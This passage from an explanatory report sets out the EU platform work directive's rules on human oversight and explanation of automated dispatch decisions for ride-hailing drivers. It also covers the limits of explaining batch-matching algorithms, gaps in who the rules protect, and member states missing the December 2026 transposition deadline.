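| Oversight | Evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives, and have staff who can overrule the software |
| Account suspensions | Have a human make the decision and give written reasons |
| Individual decisions | Explain them on request and answer a request for review within two weeks |
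| Personal data | Not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations |

Some dispatch systems would be easier to explain than others. DiDi's 2022 system has explicit coefficients for fares, location values and pickup penalties, which the company could disclose. A network like GenMatch, which rescores the remaining pairs after each choice, has no fixed set of weights to disclose. Even simple weights don't fully explain a match, because the solver's choice depends on every other driver and order in the batch. The company might truthfully tell a driver that another driver was in a worse location, but the driver couldn't check this without seeing the other driver's data.

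It is also unclear what counts as a decision. A driver who receives a poor trip can ask about it, but one who receives nothing for 40 minutes may have lost out in 1,200 two-second batches. The directive doesn't say whether the platform has to explain each of those as a decision, and national courts will probably have to settle this.

The transparency rules apply to self-employed drivers as well as employees, but the rights to an explanation and a review don't cover people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU law on online platforms. Depending on how courts read that law, this could exclude some self-employed drivers, who may need these rights most. Riders get no comparable rights from the directive, so people in a suburb where cars had stopped coming couldn't use it to find out why.

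Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had the required laws the day before the deadline, and that about half of the other states were debating bills. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, counted four states with the laws after the deadline and reported unions' warnings that other governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

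The fourth state is Lithuania, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same count. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. On deadline day the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively," according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A directive binds governments, so drivers in the remaining countries generally can't enforce it against a private company yet. For now, they have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.
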